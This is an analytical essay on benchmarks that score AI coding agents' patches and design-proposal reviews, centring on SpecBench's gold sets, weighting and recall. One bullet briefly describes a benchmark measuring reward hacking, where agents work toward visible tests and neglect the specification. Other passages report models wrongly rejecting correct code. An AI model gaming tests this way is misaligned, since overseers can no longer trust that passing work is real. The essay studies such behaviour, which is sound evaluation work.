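A patch that satisfies three constraints and breaks a fourth therefore counts as a violation. This is strict, but a maintainer would also send back a patch with one serious flaw.

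### Passing the tests and satisfying the constraints

Three agents passed the tests on 70 to 77 percent of issues in the part of SWE-Shield built from Verified, but satisfied the design constraints on 33 to 43 percent. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages that Yu, Wang and colleagues publish.

| Agent (model) | Passes tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Satisfied, among passing patches | Satisfied, among failing patches |
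|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi-v1.5 (Kimi K2) | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% | 36% | 24% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% | 41% | 35% |
| Live-SWE-agent (Gemini 3 Pro) | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% | 45% | 36% |

Four models ran inside the same agent, SWE-agent, on the harder part, built from Pro. Their pass rates ranged from 13 to 43 percent, while their satisfaction rates varied less, from 39 to 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rates on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tests on fewer than one in seven issues but satisfied the constraints on 41.5 percent. Across all settings, the violation rate reached 43 percent in the paper's results table but 46 percent in its text.

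A patch can respect a project's design and still not fix the bug, so a high satisfaction rate is no substitute for passing the tests. What Yu, Wang and colleagues wanted to know is whether the two go together. They measured this with Cramér's V, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly two classifications are linked. Suppose an agent writes 200 patches with these (invented) results:

| | Satisfies the constraints | Doesn't satisfy them | Total |
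|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Fails the tests | 20 | 30 | 50 |

For a two-by-two table like this one, V is the absolute difference between the two diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here the diagonal products are 60 × 30 and 90 × 20, both 1,800, so V is 0. If every passing patch satisfied the constraints and no failing patch did, V would be 1.

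The agent in this example has a pass rate of 75 percent. That figure gives no information about design, because 40 percent of the patches that pass the tests satisfy the design constraints, and so do 40 percent of those that fail. If a better model passed the tests on all 200 tasks and the pattern held, 120 of its patches would still violate the constraints.

The measured values of V ranged from 0 to 0.116, and none was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Yu, Wang and colleagues call these values negligible, which is a little too strong. Lingxi had the highest value. Its passing patches satisfied the constraints 36 percent of the time and its failing patches 24 percent, a difference most people would consider worth knowing about. For all three agents in the first table, passing patches satisfied the constraints more often than failing ones, by 6 to 13 percentage points. But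 each agent had only 56 to 72 failing patches, too few to distinguish a weak link from none.

The paper excludes neutral results, according to its text, but its values of V match a calculation that counts neutral patches as not satisfying the constraints. The same is true of the columns it labels as passing the tests while violating a constraint, so the 42 percent of Live-SWE-agent's patches reported there include some that broke no rule. The safe reading is that more than half of each agent's passing patches on the Verified part were not rated "satisfied", and that passing the tests is weak evidence of good design.

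### How reliable the verifier is

These results depend on three language models correctly judging whether a patch follows a rule. Yu, Wang and colleagues report that at least two of the three models agreed 95 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because at least two would agree 78 percent of the time if each picked one of the three labels at random.

In a more informative comparison, two experts assessed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8 percent of them. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.79 is too high for 80.8 percent agreement. When two raters use three labels about equally often, that level of agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.71, and less if one label dominates.

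Errors at that rate weaken the claim that passing and complying are unrelated, because random mistakes in a measurement make any link look weaker than it is. If the verifier swapped "satisfied" and "not satisfied" at random in a fifth of cases, a true V of about 0.19 would show up as Lingxi's 0.116. Faulty tests add noise to the pass/fail results too. But noise of this size can't make a strong link disappear, so the results still support the milder claim that passing and complying are not strongly related.

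Verifier errors affect the violation rate more, because one mistaken verdict is enough to mark a whole patch as a violation. Suppose a patch satisfies all four constraints that apply to it, and the verifier has a 5 percent chance of wrongly calling each one violated. About 19 percent of such patches would then count as violations. A human baseline would show how much of the violation rate comes from these errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues don't give one, although they mention that some of the human-written gold patches don't fully respect the constraints either.

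This bears on their last experiment, in which they gave each agent the constraints for its issue and told it to revise its patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9 to 35.3. No agent got below 30 percent, and all but GPT-5 passed slightly fewer tests. One constraint required an agent to reuse the project's existing `min` and `max` functions, but in its revised patch the agent still used its own code in some cases. That is a real failure to follow an instruction, but some of the patches still counted as violations may well be ones that a person would have accepted.

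### What maintainers decided

The obvious way around an unreliable verifier is to ask the people who decide what goes into a project. In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents wrote for 95 tasks. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For its main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the tests and assumed the maintainers would have rejected the rest.

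The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68 percent of them, though all 47 had been merged years before.

METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68 percent. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, the model scores 50, because it did half as well as the human patches. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower than their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counting every patch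 rated above 80 percent gave much the same result.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each of these refusals: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, which includes verbose code and disregard for the project's standards. Only the poor-quality category comes close to covering design violations, and it also includes matters of style. The other two reasons are functional failures that the tests didn't catch. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that didn't solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were about quality alone. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

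METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the agents can do. Human contributors get comments and try again, while the agents had one attempt. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the problems reviewers raised. The human patches in the comparison were final versions, revised in review.

The same caution applies to SWE-Shield, perhaps more strongly. Its system counts a review suggestion as adopted if the code violated it before the review and followed it afterwards. When the suggestion came from the review of the fix itself, the human contributor had made the same mistake in the first draft, so agents are falling short of a standard that the contributor also met only after review.

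### FrontierCode 2.0

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025, so the best evidence for current models is FrontierCode, which has maintainers write down in advance what they would accept. More than twenty maintainers set tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and a patch that misses one scores zero. The other criteria cover things like readability and aren't required for merging. A patch that meets every blocker scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

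Ordinary tests check some of the criteria, and Lu and colleagues describe new methods for checking the others. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. It also checks whether the patch changed files it didn't need to change. If a good patch fails only because it uses a different function name, a language model adapts the tests to fit. A language model also assesses code quality by checking the patch against a written instruction.

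Language models therefore still do part of the judging, but they use criteria that a maintainer wrote for that specific task. Each maintainer also had to test the criteria before they were used, by trying to get a bad solution accepted and checking that an unusual but good one wasn't rejected.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers than the previous version, 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8, Grok 4.7 with 28.6 and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3. Grok trailed Opus by 17 points, compared with 7 on version 1.1.

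The share of patches that maintainers would merge must be at least as high as these scores, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points on the other criteria. The scores also measure more than design. Many of the blockers concern correctness, and version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. A model with excellent taste in design could still lose most of its points in these areas.

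Outsiders can't easily find out, because the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers the earlier version, is labeled "Not enough info". Others can still run the benchmark. The *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page lists Artificial Analysis's own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each.

### Whether this supports testing without code

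SWE-Shield, METR's study and FrontierCode use different judges, and all three find that a patch can pass its tests and still be one the project shouldn't take. Even if pass rates are a poor measure of design judgement, a score for reviewing proposals could be just as poor, so these findings don't show that a benchmark for design judgement should leave out the code. Testing that would require giving the same agents both coding and proposal-review tasks, then checking whether those that review proposals well also write code that respects a project's design. None of the three included a specification-review task.

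The match is probably only partial, because many of the constraints that agents broke concern details that appear once somebody writes the code. A proposal for file locking might never mention which error to catch, so a reviewer would have nothing to object to. But a reviewer who knew that Django has to work with several databases could have raised the choice between `distinct()` and `Exists()` before anyone wrote a line.

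The agents in the revision experiment were given the constraints and still broke many of them, even allowing for the verifier's mistakes. An agent that can state a rule may not follow it, and a benchmark without code would give it full credit for stating the rule.

FrontierCode shows another way to address weak tests, which is to keep the code and grade more of it. This takes over 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task, but it measures design in the patch itself, where these studies found it lacking.

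## How SpecBench scores a review of a design proposal

To turn public discussions of proposals into a percentage score for an agent, Hamblin and colleagues had to list the separate concerns in each discussion, decide how much each concern counts, limit the number of findings an agent may submit, and find a way to judge which findings match which concerns.

SpecBench takes its proposals from five open-source projects: Kubernetes; React, a library for building user interfaces; the programming language Rust; TVM, which compiles machine-learning models for different kinds of chips; and vLLM, which runs large language models for many users at once. All five projects discuss large changes in public and keep the discussions. Nobody had to hire experts to review the proposals for the benchmark, because experts had already reviewed them in those discussions.

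### What the agent can look up

The agent is not allowed to use the internet or later project history, because it could look up the answers there. The review comments are on GitHub, and later versions of the code show how the maintainers settled each question. The agent can still read earlier RFCs and their discussions.

The earlier discussions are useful because large projects often return to old ideas. Kubernetes contributors had already debated gang scheduling under the name "coscheduling", and eight of GPT-5.4's nineteen findings cite an earlier proposal or the discussion of one. One of these findings concerns labels, the tags that users attach to pods. The older proposal avoided using labels to connect pods to their group because searching by label would be slow in a large cluster. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the new proposal brought labels back as an option without evidence that the problem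 had gone away.

No reviewer's concern in the gold set matches that finding. Of the eight findings that cite earlier proposals, two matched a reviewer's concern, compared with five of the other eleven. These numbers are too small to support a general rule, but the 2025 reviewers evidently revisited old arguments less than GPT-5.4 did.

### Four kinds of deficiency

SpecBench asks for deficiencies of four kinds, and the gang-scheduling proposal has examples of each.

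An omission is something the proposal should cover but doesn't. Kubernetes users can already set rules about where pods may run, such as "never put two of these on the same machine". The proposal didn't state whether all these rules would still work for a group of pods that have to start together.

A passage is ambiguous if competent readers could understand it in different ways. For example, one Kubernetes Workload can contain several groups of pods, such as a training job's workers and the processes that coordinate them. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the scheduler would wait until every group could start or schedule each group separately, so two developers could build different schedulers from the same text. In the current specification, the scheduler handles each group independently.

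A proposal is inconsistent if two parts of it can't both hold. GPT-5.4 found a case involving controllers, the programs that create pods on a user's behalf. According to the proposal, existing controllers would work "without changes". But every pod in a group also needed a new field that no existing controller could fill in. The Kubernetes project now acknowledges that controllers may need minor changes, and requires them to create the necessary objects in the right order.

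A proposal is incorrect if it depends on a false assumption, even if the text is clear and internally consistent. For example, the original design depended on one Workload holding all of a job's groups, but the storage limit can prevent this.

These classes overlap. The conflict over controllers is an inconsistency, but the statement that they need no changes was also incorrect. The overlap doesn't affect the score, because the number of points for a match doesn't depend on its class.

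### From comments to a weighted gold set

The gold set comes from reviewers' comments on the proposal. For gang scheduling, the comments date from 23 September to 6 October 2025, and each of the fifteen entries records who raised the concern and where in the discussion to find it. An entry may combine several comments, and the one about the timeout draws on comments by five people.

A concern can stay in the gold set even if someone answered it immediately. For example, when a reviewer asked whether pods in one group could have different priorities, a contributor replied that this shouldn't be supported. The question still counts because the proposal didn't contain that rule. This is fair to the agent, which sees only the first version of the proposal and can't know how contributors would reply.

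Some concerns matter much more than others, so a panel of language models rates every item. An item is "core" if its average rating is at least 3 and at least two-thirds of the panel endorse it; otherwise it is "extended". The two-thirds rule prevents one very high rating from making an item core by pulling up the average.

A core item is worth one point and an extended item half a point:

score = (core matches + ½ × extended matches) ÷ (core items + ½ × extended items)

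Eleven of the gang-scheduling items are core and four are extended, so the maximum is 11 + 2 = 13 points. The extended items make up 27 percent of the list, but an agent that found only those four would score 15 percent. This weighting keeps an agent from scoring well by finding minor problems while missing the main ones.

The panel rates how important a concern looks, which may differ from how important it turns out to be. It classed the question about the two on-off switches as extended, although the maintainers later merged the switches. It also classed the question about placement rules as extended, but Kubernetes now has a long passage on it, with a warning that the scheduler may fail to place a group whose pods depend on each other's location, even when a valid placement exists.

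### A limit on the number of findings

SpecBench limits an agent's findings to 1.25 times the number of items in the gold set, rounded up. Without a limit, an agent could list every question that anyone might ask about any proposal, and some would match gold items. Gang scheduling has 15 gold items, so the limit is 19 (1.25 × 15 = 18.75).

The score counts only matches, so a wrong finding within the limit doesn't lower it. An agent therefore has no reason to leave out a doubtful finding if it still has room, and GPT-5.4 submitted all nineteen findings it was allowed. If each finding can match only one concern, even a perfect reviewer who submitted nineteen would have four unmatched findings and a precision of no more than 79 percent.

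GPT-5.4 would have got the same score on this proposal with a limit of fifteen findings, if it had kept them in the same order. All seven of its matches are among its first fifteen findings, and the last four findings matched nothing. With a limit of ten, it would have had four matches.

### When two findings count as the same

Before comparing the two lists, SpecBench puts every item into the same three-part form. The subject is the part of the proposal that the item is about, the predicate is what is wrong with it, and the impact is the harm that could follow. For example, a proposal might require passwords to have at least twelve characters. If a reviewer asks about spaces, the subject is the minimum length, the predicate is the lack of a rule for spaces, and the impact might be that the website accepts a password that the phone app rejects.

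This makes it easier to compare a reviewer's brief remark with an agent's long paragraph, but it removes much of the agent's evidence. GPT-5.4 named the files and earlier proposals it relied on in its original findings, but the short versions mostly leave these out, which makes a well-supported finding hard to tell from a good guess.

Two judge models then make four judgements in total on whether a finding and a concern describe the same deficiency, and at least three must favour a match for the pair to pass. This rule is meant to reduce the effect of a single odd verdict, but it also makes doubtful cases more likely to fail. If the judgements were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of favouring a match, the pair would pass 31 percent of the time. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would pass 95 percent of the time. Real judgements are probably not independent, especially two by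 the same model, so the rule will filter out fewer errors than these figures suggest.

### Scoring the gang-scheduling review

The contributors wanted to let users run all-or-nothing jobs on a standard Kubernetes cluster without installing anything extra. Others had already built gang scheduling outside the standard scheduler at least four times, according to Kubernetes.

The table lists the reviewers' fifteen concerns and the GPT-5.4 findings that the judges matched to them. A namespace is a part of a cluster that keeps one team's objects separate from another's, and an autoscaler adds machines when a cluster needs more.

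| Reviewers' concern | Weight | Matching finding by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a pod whose Workload is missing | Core | None |
| When a group may evict running pods | Core | None |
| How competing groups retry without blocking each other | Core | The proposal has no policy for avoiding deadlock |
| When the timeout starts and what it does | Core | Releasing resources may fail if some pods have already started |
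| Which fields may change during scheduling | Core | The proposal has no rules for changing fields once pods exist |
| Whether a pod may refer to a Workload in another namespace | Core | The proposal has no rules for namespaces or for deleting Workloads |
| How a pod shows which group it belongs to | Core | The proposal leaves two incompatible methods open |
| Whether pods in a group may differ in priority | Core | None |
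| What users can see about a group's status | Core | The status fields are "TBD" |
| How the whole process works, from reserving resources to retrying | Core | None |
| How the feature works with an autoscaler | Core | The proposal doesn't define what an autoscaler can rely on |
| Whether several groups in a Workload start together | Extended | None |
| Which placement rules still work | Extended | None |
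| Why the feature has two switches | Extended | None |
| Why the test plan is nearly empty | Extended | None |

GPT-5.4 matched seven core items and no extended ones, so its score is 7 ÷ 13, or 54 percent. This is higher than its unweighted recall of 47 percent because the extended items it missed count only half as much as core items. Each core match adds almost eight points to the score.

### A clear match and a doubtful miss

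The three-part form shows why some decisions were easier than others. The next table compares a concern the judges matched with one they didn't. For the unmatched concern, which is about the whole process, the table includes GPT-5.4's two closest findings.

| Item | Subject | What is wrong | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on status | The Workload's status fields and events | They are "TBD" | Operators can't diagnose failures, timeouts and retries |
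| GPT-5.4 on status | The Workload's status | It is "TBD" | Operators and autoscalers can't see what state a group is in |
| Reviewers on the whole process | How a group gets admitted and started | Nothing describes reservation, rollback, timeout and retry from the user's side | Developers may build incompatible schedulers |
| GPT-5.4 on the algorithm | The scheduling steps | Nothing defines where all-or-nothing treatment begins or what each step reserves | Nobody can properly review or build the feature |
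| GPT-5.4 on the timeout | Releasing resources when time runs out | Nothing covers pods that have already started | The scheduler can't keep its promise, and resources may stay blocked |

The two items about status have the same subject and flaw and similar impacts, so any competent reader would call them a match.

The concern about the whole process is harder to score. The scheduler admits a pod to a queue, picks a machine, reserves resources there, and then assigns the pod to that machine. A reviewer wanted a section explaining how a group would go through these stages and what would happen if it failed partway. In one finding, GPT-5.4 criticised the vague description of the stages, and in another, the lack of a workable rollback. Together, the two findings cover much of what the reviewer asked for, but neither covers all of it.

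Rejecting both is defensible, because the reviewer wanted an explanation that a user could follow, while GPT-5.4 addressed the scheduler's internal workings. The judges were more lenient about the timeout. The reviewers had asked when the clock starts, what it measures and what happens when it runs out. GPT-5.4 addressed only the last of these, and the judges accepted this as a match for the whole concern.

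In both cases GPT-5.4 found part of a larger concern, but it got full credit for one and none for the other. Either decision could reasonably have gone the other way. Rejecting the timeout match would have lowered the score to 6 ÷ 13, or 46 percent, while accepting one of the findings about the process would have raised it to 8 ÷ 13, or 62 percent.

### What GPT-5.4 missed

One of the four missed core concerns, about preemption, turned out to be central to the project. In preemption, the scheduler evicts running pods to make room for more important ones. With a group, it might evict several pods to fit the first members and then find no room for the rest, which would stop other people's work for nothing. The reviewers warned that this could happen repeatedly and asked when a group would be allowed to evict pods.

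GPT-5.4 mentioned preemption only in a list of policies that the proposal lacked, alongside queue order and fairness. The Kubernetes maintainers now call proper support for preemption "a critical requirement" for making gang scheduling fully functional. They wrote a separate proposal about preemption for whole groups and made it a condition for the beta release. Preemption was a large part of their work in the year after September 2025, when a reviewer would have needed to raise it.

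GPT-5.4 also didn't ask whether pods in the same group could have different priorities. When this was raised, the contributor replied that it shouldn't be a supported use, but Kubernetes now suggests it as a workaround when one pod must be placed near another. Giving the dependent pod a lower priority makes the scheduler place the other one first.

The extended items that GPT-5.4 missed include the easiest one to notice, an unfinished test plan. Kubernetes proposals follow a long template with a section for the test plan, and the contributors had left most of that section as placeholders. GPT-5.4 caught a misspelled field name in the code sketch but didn't mention the test plan. It may have treated the plan as unnecessary in an early proposal, or kept its nineteen places for other issues.

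### Findings without a match

GPT-5.4's finding about losing track of waiting pods in a restart, one of its twelve unmatched findings, is well supported. GPT-5.4 found the relevant file in the code and an earlier Kubernetes proposal describing how decisions kept only in memory are lost when the scheduler restarts or another copy takes over. Its question was whether a waiting group would then start anyway, stay blocked, or be restored from other records.

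The question is sensible and concerns a real property of the design. A restart may do less harm than GPT-5.4 suggested, because the pods and their Workload are stored outside the scheduler, so a restarted scheduler could probably read them again and start over. Recovery would be harder if the restart came after some members had received their machines and others hadn't. A maintainer might well have welcomed a sentence on this, but nobody in the gold set asked for one, so the question received no credit.

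Other findings went unmatched because they overlap with a finding that had already matched. One GPT-5.4 finding was that the proposal had no rules for namespaces, and another was that a pod's reference to its Workload should be limited to the same namespace. Both are close to the reviewers' concern about references between namespaces. The judges' final table links that concern only to the first, more general finding and lists the second as unmatched.

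Unmatched findings can therefore be wrong, trivial, repetitive, or correct and new, but SpecBench scores them all the same way. This may make the score a less valid measure of review skill.

### The published results

GPT-5.4 scored highest overall of the agents that Hamblin and colleagues tested, at 44.4 percent. It scored about ten points higher on the gang-scheduling proposal, so that example is one of its stronger reviews. The agents generally found a larger share of the core items than of the extended ones, and their scores varied between projects.

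Hamblin and colleagues call the score "accuracy", but "weighted recall" would be a better name. An accuracy of 44.4 percent means that the agent earned 44.4 percent of the points available for matching the reviewers' concerns. Readers might think it means that more than half of the agent's findings were false, but the score does not measure whether the unmatched findings were true. Because agents do better on core items, the weighted figure will tend to be higher than the plain share of concerns found, as it was for gang scheduling.

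Small differences between agents are hard to interpret because Hamblin and colleagues don't state how many proposals the benchmark contains. Suppose an agent's scores on individual proposals typically differed from its average by about 15 points. The standard error of the average would be about two points with fifty proposals and nearly five with ten. A three-point lead could be some evidence that one agent is better if there were fifty proposals, but very little if there were ten. Comparisons between projects are even less certain because each project supplies only some of the proposals.

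The results date from May 2026, and newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have since overtaken the ones in the paper. The 44.4 percent therefore shows what agents could do in the spring of 2026, not their current limit. *RepoMAS*, from September 2026, discusses SpecBench but introduces a different benchmark, ProgSpec. ProgSpec tests whether agents can work out missing requirements while they solve a problem, including from what happens when they run something. SpecBench gives agents only the documents and the code.

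Anyone looking for newer scores also has to check which SpecBench they belong to, because at least three other benchmarks have the same name:

- *SpecBench: Measuring Reward Hacking in Long-Horizon Coding Agents* (2026) sets 30 programming tasks and compares how well an agent's program does on the tests used during development and on tests held back until the end. A large gap suggests that the agent has worked towards the tests it could check against and neglected the rest of the specification.
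- *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests whether a model's answers follow written rules about behaviour and safety for a particular situation.
- Wang, Han and colleagues, in *Turning Intent into Specifications*, test whether an agent can turn a user's vague wishes into a specification. The agent can read the user's past conversations and ask clarifying questions for a fixed number of rounds.

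## What a specification-review score does and does not show

SpecBench uses people's comments on design proposals as its answer key, so its score is the share of those reviewers' concerns that an agent also raised. Reviewers write down what they noticed and thought worth raising, without trying to list every flaw. An agent can find serious flaws that nobody mentioned and get no credit for them, or score points by predicting what reviewers usually bring up.

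### Unjudged findings

Hamblin and colleagues know that the gold set is incomplete, so they treat findings outside it as "unjudged rather than incorrect". The idea comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines, and they cite a 2004 paper by Buckley and Voorhees. Assessors can't read millions of pages for every query, so they read a sample and label each page relevant or irrelevant. If a new search engine returns a page nobody has read, counting it as irrelevant would penalize the engine for returning different results. Buckley and Voorhees ignored such pages and checked how often an engine ranked the relevant pages above the irrelevant ones.

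SpecBench uses only half of this method. Search engine assessors label bad results as well as good ones, but SpecBench's gold set contains only good findings, so SpecBench does not measure precision.

Two hypothetical reviewers assess that proposal under SpecBench's rules. The first knows schedulers well and raises only issues that everyone else missed. She points out the storage limit that later contributed to a redesign, and warns that a quota could stop the creation of pods halfway through a group. Neither point is in the gold set, so she scores zero.

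The second reviewer hasn't understood the proposal but has read many Kubernetes reviews. He makes remarks that would fit almost any proposal for a new object:

- The test plan is thin.
- The status fields are undefined.
- It's unclear which fields may change later.
- The rules for namespaces are missing.
- Nothing explains how autoscalers should respond.

Five of the reviewer's nineteen findings are among the fifteen concerns. Four are core items and the fifth, the test plan, is an extended item, so he earns 4.5 of 13 points, or 35 percent. His score would be the same even if his other fourteen findings were wrong.

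Both reviewers are caricatures. A real expert would also mention some obvious gaps, and the judges might reject a remark that is too vague. Stock complaints can also be correct, since the test plan was nearly empty. But GPT-5.4 scored 54 percent on this proposal, and it would be useful to measure how much a fixed list of complaints would have scored by submitting the same list for every proposal in a project. Hamblin and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

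They plan to have experts judge a sample of the unmatched findings, which would raise the first reviewer's precision and reveal the second's mistakes. If experts accepted six of GPT-5.4's twelve unmatched findings, for example, its precision on gang scheduling would be 13 of 19, or 68 percent.

### How much a gold set leaves out

Code review has the same problem, and researchers have some idea of how large it is there. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 136 issues that experts had listed for 50 pull requests with the comments of 20 automated review tools. It found 41 concerns that the experts had not listed but that at least three separate families of tools had raised. Many of those the researchers inspected were real bugs, such as unfiltered HTML that would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Others were minor points that the experts may have left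 out on purpose. Two of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell automated review tools.

Agreement among tools isn't proof, because the tools may have learned the same mistakes. But each time people went through the 50 pull requests again, they also found real issues that the previous pass had missed, and there was no sign that they had found them all.

Some of the listed issues were wrong or debatable. One was that a method was empty, although the code's author had confirmed that this was intended. Such errors may be rare in comments from real reviews. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, checked 1,987 comments on instruction files, which set out how coding agents should behave in a project, and rejected only 25 (1.3 percent). If comments on design proposals are similar, most entries in SpecBench's gold set are valid, and the set's main weakness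 is the issues it leaves out.

The omissions could also affect which agent ranks first. Zhang and colleagues built a second benchmark that counts a tool's comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. The two benchmarks ranked 11 tools similarly by precision, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (identical rankings would give 1). Their rankings by recall did not reliably agree, because recall depends on which issues a tool is supposed to find, and experts and developers had different issues in mind. SpecBench reports only recall, so another group of maintainers might well rank the agents differently, although 11 tools is a small sample and code differs from proposals.

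### False alarms

Some researchers make the opposite choice and count every unmatched finding as wrong. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) gave models thirty documents and programs with about five planted errors in each. Precision, the share of findings that matched a planted error, was only 21 to 32 percent. A second review in the same session lowered it from 26 to 21 percent. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), acknowledges that this method penalises a model for finding a real error that was already in the text, so these precision figures are probably too low.

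*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does not report precision for its code reviewers, for the same reason that SpecBench doesn't, and warns that some of the reviewers' comments may be wrong.

A better estimate requires people to read the findings. Experts in the *CodeReviewBench* study judged that 60.7 percent of 150 comments by review tools identified real issues. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), reviewers assessed 24 reported mismatches between documents and code. A majority called 15 genuine and seven false, and the vote on the other two was tied. Those 24 were a screened sample, and neither study covers design proposals. Still, it would be surprising if nearly all of an agent's unmatched findings on a proposal were correct.

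Models can also report faults that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions met a written requirement. Each requirement came with a correct function and a faulty one. When asked only for a yes or no, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26 percent of the correct functions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Its rejection rate rose to 36 percent when it also had to explain a rejection and supply a fix. With the same change, GPT-4o's rate rose from 26 to 73 percent.

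These models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The effect of the request is still relevant because SpecBench requires a list of defects and lets the agent include more than the reviewers found. Jin and Chen included correct functions, but every proposal in SpecBench has drawn substantial criticism, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can accept a sound one.

In 14 percent of the wrong rejections, the model had added a requirement that wasn't in the task. This is clearly an error when reviewing a finished function with a fixed requirement, but a reviewer of a proposal should look for missing requirements, so someone who knows the project has to decide whether the addition is necessary. GPT-5.4's question about scheduler restarts could point to an important omission or be an unnecessary demand, depending on what Kubernetes guarantees its users.

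Jin and Chen removed many false alarms by running the code. When a model rejected a function and offered a fix, they tested both versions and overturned the rejection if both passed and behaved the same way. This cut the average rate of wrong rejections on HumanEval from 55 to 16 percent across the five models. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also relies on running code, with tests generated from human reviewers' comments. A proposal has no code to run, so specification review lacks one of the easier ways to check whether a complaint is justified.

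### What human reviewers find

Hamblin and colleagues conclude from the top score of 44.4 percent that agents have substantial room for improvement. That may be true, but they haven't measured how well people do on the same task. Older experiments suggest that people could score well below 100 percent.

In 1995 Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which students searched requirements documents for faults. Porter and Votta repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent, a telecommunications company, and reported the results in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The developers worked in teams of three. Each member read a document for up to two hours, and the team then met to agree on a list of faults. One document, for a water-level monitoring system, had 42 known faults, and the other, for a car's cruise control, had 26. These faults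 came from the original documents or from adapting them to a standard format, and none were planted.

The professional teams found between 12 and 55 percent of the known faults. Teams that read without a set method or with a general checklist averaged 21 percent, while teams whose members each followed a detailed procedure for one class of fault averaged 38 percent. Students did better, averaging 35 and 51 percent respectively, perhaps because they were taking a course in formal methods and most of each document used a formal notation.

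A score of 44 percent doesn't mean that an agent is less than half as good as an expert. If chance determined which 38 percent of a document's flaws a team found, the team would also find, on average, 38 percent of the flaws on any other team's list. Real teams would overlap more because some flaws are easier to see, but a second group of Kubernetes maintainers reading the gang-scheduling proposal might still miss many of the first group's fifteen concerns. The comparison with the Kubernetes reviewers is rough, since they had weeks and knew the project well.

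A flaw that somebody notices may still go unrecorded. In the professional teams, individual members spotted about 7 percent of the faults but didn't get them onto the team's list. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked them out of reporting the faults, or that they forgot them. Either could also happen in a public discussion.

Hamblin and colleagues recognise that reviewers have different priorities, such as performance for one expert and compatibility for another. Their panel of language models reduces the weight of one person's preoccupation, but it can't add a concern that a different maintainer would have raised.

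The panel may also share the agents' preferences. Hamblin and colleagues attribute the agents' higher scores on core items to wider agreement on those items. But that agreement was among models, which may simply rate highly the kinds of concern they tend to raise. The weights make only a modest difference, at least for gang scheduling. Hamblin and colleagues plan to have domain experts check the labels, to measure how well people do on the benchmark, and to report how far the experts agree with each other. The level of expert agreement would give a better idea of the highest score one can reasonably expect.

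### Accepted proposals and public discussions

SpecBench includes only proposals that the projects accepted, so it contains few objections serious enough to stop one. GPT-5.4's first finding on the gang scheduling proposal was that it didn't justify building the feature into the core of Kubernetes when a plugin might be enough. None of the reviewers' fifteen concerns is similar. If the maintainers had rejected the proposal, an objection like this could have been the most important entry in the gold set. Hamblin and colleagues intend to add proposals that failed, stalled or changed heavily.

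Their plans don't mention contamination. Keeping an agent off the internet doesn't help if the model read the review discussion during training, because a model that remembered a reviewer's question about timeouts would look the same as one that thought of the question itself.

A case in the study by Yang and colleagues shows how later knowledge can affect a review. They ran three review tools, without web access, on past changes to instruction files. One file described Java 21 as the latest version with long-term support, which the human reviewer had confirmed. Two of the tools marked this as wrong and gave Java 25 as the latest. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication, but Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025. The two tools had probably learned about it in training and applied that knowledge to an older file. Although later knowledge counted against the tools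 in this case, knowing how a feature turned out would help on SpecBench.

Researchers could test for this by comparing an agent's scores on proposals from before and after its training cutoff, as they have done for SWE-bench. All five projects review proposals in public, so new ones should be easy to collect. The benchmark is now also on GitHub, so its answers may end up in the training data of future models.

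### Planting the defects

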